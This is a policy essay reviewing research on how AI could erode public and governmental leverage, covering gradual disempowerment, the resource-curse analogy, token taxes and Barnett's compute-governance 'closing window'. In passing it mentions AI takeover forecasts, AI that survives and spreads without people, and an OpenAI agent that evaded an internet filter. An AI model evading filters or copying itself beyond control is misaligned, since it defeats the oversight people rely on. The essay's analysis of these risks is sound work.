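People who follow the evidence closely disagree about which case is more realistic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027.

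In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on tests with clear right answers. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His data are valuable because they come from actual work, but they cover only a few months, and Anthropic had not published comparable figures. A government or a movement would be unwise to rely on either forecast.

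### Why governments and companies need people

Even a campaign with plenty of time might fail if nobody needed its members. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, people keep institutions working for them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because companies and governments need their work, taxes and obedience. Pay for labour is equal to about 60% of US national output, for example, and consumer spending to about 70%.

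Kulveit and colleagues think that as AI became cheaper and better than human workers, people would lose the influence they have because their work is needed, and that their influence through voting and consumer choice would then weaken too. A strike would put little pressure on an employer who could run the business with AI. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content.

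Rulers also depend on soldiers and police. A ruler can't treat the population too badly if the army comes from it, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while others overthrow him. Autonomous weapons would fire when ordered to, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts.

The public could lose influence without anyone plotting against it. A company that kept human staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a country that did the same might fall behind its rivals. People might not notice their loss of influence at first, because the economy could grow quickly and make many of them richer. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would be unable to afford necessities.

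Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on the government for their living and it would no longer need their taxes. They suggest other measures, such as human oversight of important decisions and AI "delegates" that could argue for people's interests fast enough to keep up. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

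### Lessons from oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. Governments that live on oil depend less on their citizens for money, and many neglect them. Economists call the poor performance of such countries the resource curse.

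AI could have the same effect as oil on countries that now tax a wide range of work. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest that the AI curse will have arrived when other countries' finances look more like Saudi Arabia's. They expect it to be worse than the oil curse because oil still takes workers to extract and eventually runs out.

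Drago and Laine's examples show that the resource curse isn't inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt had led some oil-rich autocrats, including Oman's, to build welfare states. Popular pressure therefore worked in Oman even though the government didn't need the people's taxes. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers could return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make a revolt far less threatening.

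Norway escaped the resource curse by peaceful means. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but it may not hold for AI, since even Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work.

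*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and urges governments to adopt it while they still have a reason to care about voters. Voters who want a share of the gains from AI should demand it before they lose their bargaining power. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

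### Whether people would really lose their influence

The simplest objection is that people would still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that voters could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the gains, for instance through a basic income. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but have plenty of political influence. However, they live in states that depend on younger workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens' work.

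Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that might slow it, such as strikes and organised resistance. He expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form one political bloc and people who lose from it to form another. Many of the losers would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, because the European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States.

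He is right that people would probably resist, but his historical examples, the Luddites and the Swing rioters, are less reassuring because the government defeated both with soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that objecting will become less effective, not that nobody will object. The two accounts are compatible if people still have leverage for some years and use it, as Hollywood writers did in 2023, when studios couldn't yet replace them.

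AI might also give people more time for politics. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that lack of time has always limited self-government, and that AI could remove this limit by doing people's jobs. Its model is ancient Athens, where enough citizens had time to govern. But Athens also relied on its poorer citizens to row its warships, which gave them power that free time alone would not give.

Opponents of data centres have leverage that doesn't depend on their work. Companies need local land, water and electricity, and often the local council's permission. AI would still need somewhere to run even if it replaced every local worker, so this leverage could last longer than the power to strike, but only while companies want to build in places where residents have a say in the decision and officials respect the result.

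### Officials with better tools

Britain's factory inspectors struggled to check how long each person had worked, but an inspector with AI could compare every worker's time records overnight. Regulators could also use AI to read a developer's safety reports and test logs, which may soon be too long for people to check without help. Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to appeal to governments because they work around the clock and apply rules consistently.

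Better analysis doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial of a system that helped a government detect tax fraud. It identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist. But the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Jennifer Pahlka found much the same weakness in American government websites.

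Bullock and colleagues describe two ways in which AGI could push a country out of the "narrow corridor" between an overbearing state and a powerless one. In one, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control people more closely than any earlier government could. In the other, companies and private groups gain so much from AGI that the state can no longer govern them, which leaves an "absent Leviathan".

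Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers in the work of individual officials, the structure of agencies and the ways voters influence government. An official who decides on a benefit claim can make an exception for an unusual case. If software decides every claim, its designers have made most of those choices in advance, and a mistake can affect every claimant at once. They therefore recommend keeping people in real control of decisions, protecting privacy by technical means and finding new ways for citizens to take part.

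The absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern effectively, seems the more immediate danger in regulating frontier models. Developers can use their newest models before anyone else, while officials have to buy access or ask for it. Britain's testers lost access to some models after a request from another government. Regulators would depend on a developer even more if they used its own AI to check on it.

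A government could use AI to oversee companies effectively and still leave its citizens worse off. A system that searches company records for safety violations could also search private messages for signs of a planned protest. Officials would then gain power over both companies and the public, and people would have to insist on limits to surveillance while officials still had to respond to public pressure.

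### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Officials who wait too long to restrain AI development may find that their tools for doing so no longer work. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what would stop governments from acting if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

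Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let rival countries check that they were complying. The plan works because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, although a few are enough to run it once it exists.

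He identifies fifteen developments that could ruin such a plan, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods that need less computing power for training; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; a more divided world |
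| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections; lack of credible penalties |

The opportunity could disappear quickly as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, developers could train an equally capable one on 100 chips after a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster rate. Inspectors would find 100 chips far harder to detect than 100,000.

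Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte, which many home computers can store, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted every copy couldn't prove to its rivals that it had done so.

Public dependence on AI would affect popular pressure most directly. If people rely on AI for their jobs, medical care or companionship, they may oppose restrictions they would have accepted earlier. Companies could encourage this opposition by promising benefits that haven't arrived yet, or by using AI to influence opinion. Barnett suggests letting people keep using existing models while governments stop the development of more dangerous ones, so that restraint would require giving up less. He acknowledges that job losses or misuse could turn people against AI instead.

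Three of the four developments he considers reversible are political, and campaigners could help with those, for instance by reducing companies' influence over legislators. Nearly all the other developments need officials to act early on technical matters such as chip tracking, which favours direction by governments. But governments may not take even these steps without pressure, since the US government abandoned a reporting rule that would have cost companies very little.

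Barnett's proposals, like radical optionality, keep choices open for a later government. But his standard of success is demanding. He acknowledges that monitoring every large training run matters less to a government that would accept more risk and rely on legal liability or company reports. He also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He takes this as a reason to act early, but a sceptic could say that this uncertainty makes it hard to test the claim that the window is closing.

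### What the public can see

Fallout from nuclear tests got into children's milk, and GM soybeans turned up in ordinary food, so people had something to object to that campaigners could explain in a sentence. People have much less to object to when a company uses an AI model only inside its own offices. The company's engineers might use the model to speed up research for months before anyone else learned what it could do. For example, the public heard only afterwards about the OpenAI agent that evaded an internet filter.

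Company secrecy could leave officials almost as badly informed as the public, which would give companies an advantage over both. Barnett warns that without better access, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model and release it before the government knew it existed. He recommends compulsory reports on what models can do, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps inspectors stationed permanently inside companies, like those at American nuclear plants. The public could benefit from some of this information, but only if officials published it. Otherwise, reporting rules would mainly strengthen officials.

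Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. The hundreds of company employees who signed the July 2026 letter acted on such expectations without waiting for visible harm. But when researchers tested which messages about AI Americans found compelling, warnings of extinction came last, so expectation alone may not move many people.

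A public accident can change the situation within weeks. Andy Burnham found it hard to believe how much more prominent AI had become in Britain between July and November 2026, a period that began with the attack on Hugging Face. Drago and Laine call a catastrophe caused by AI a "warning shot" if it doesn't threaten humanity's existence but may be a sign of worse to come. They expect small malfunctions to change policy least, and note that companies have a motive to describe a deliberate act by an AI system as a glitch.

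Drago and Laine also fear what governments would do after a serious accident. Proposals that look impossible now, such as a single authority over all advanced AI, could pass quickly once people were frightened, and officials might keep the new powers long after the danger had passed. They would rather prevent accidents with defensive technology than rely on officials to give up power later. Their fear is reasonable, but it applies less to narrower rules that a legislature has already debated. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, for example, Congress already had a drug bill to work from and didn't need emergency powers.
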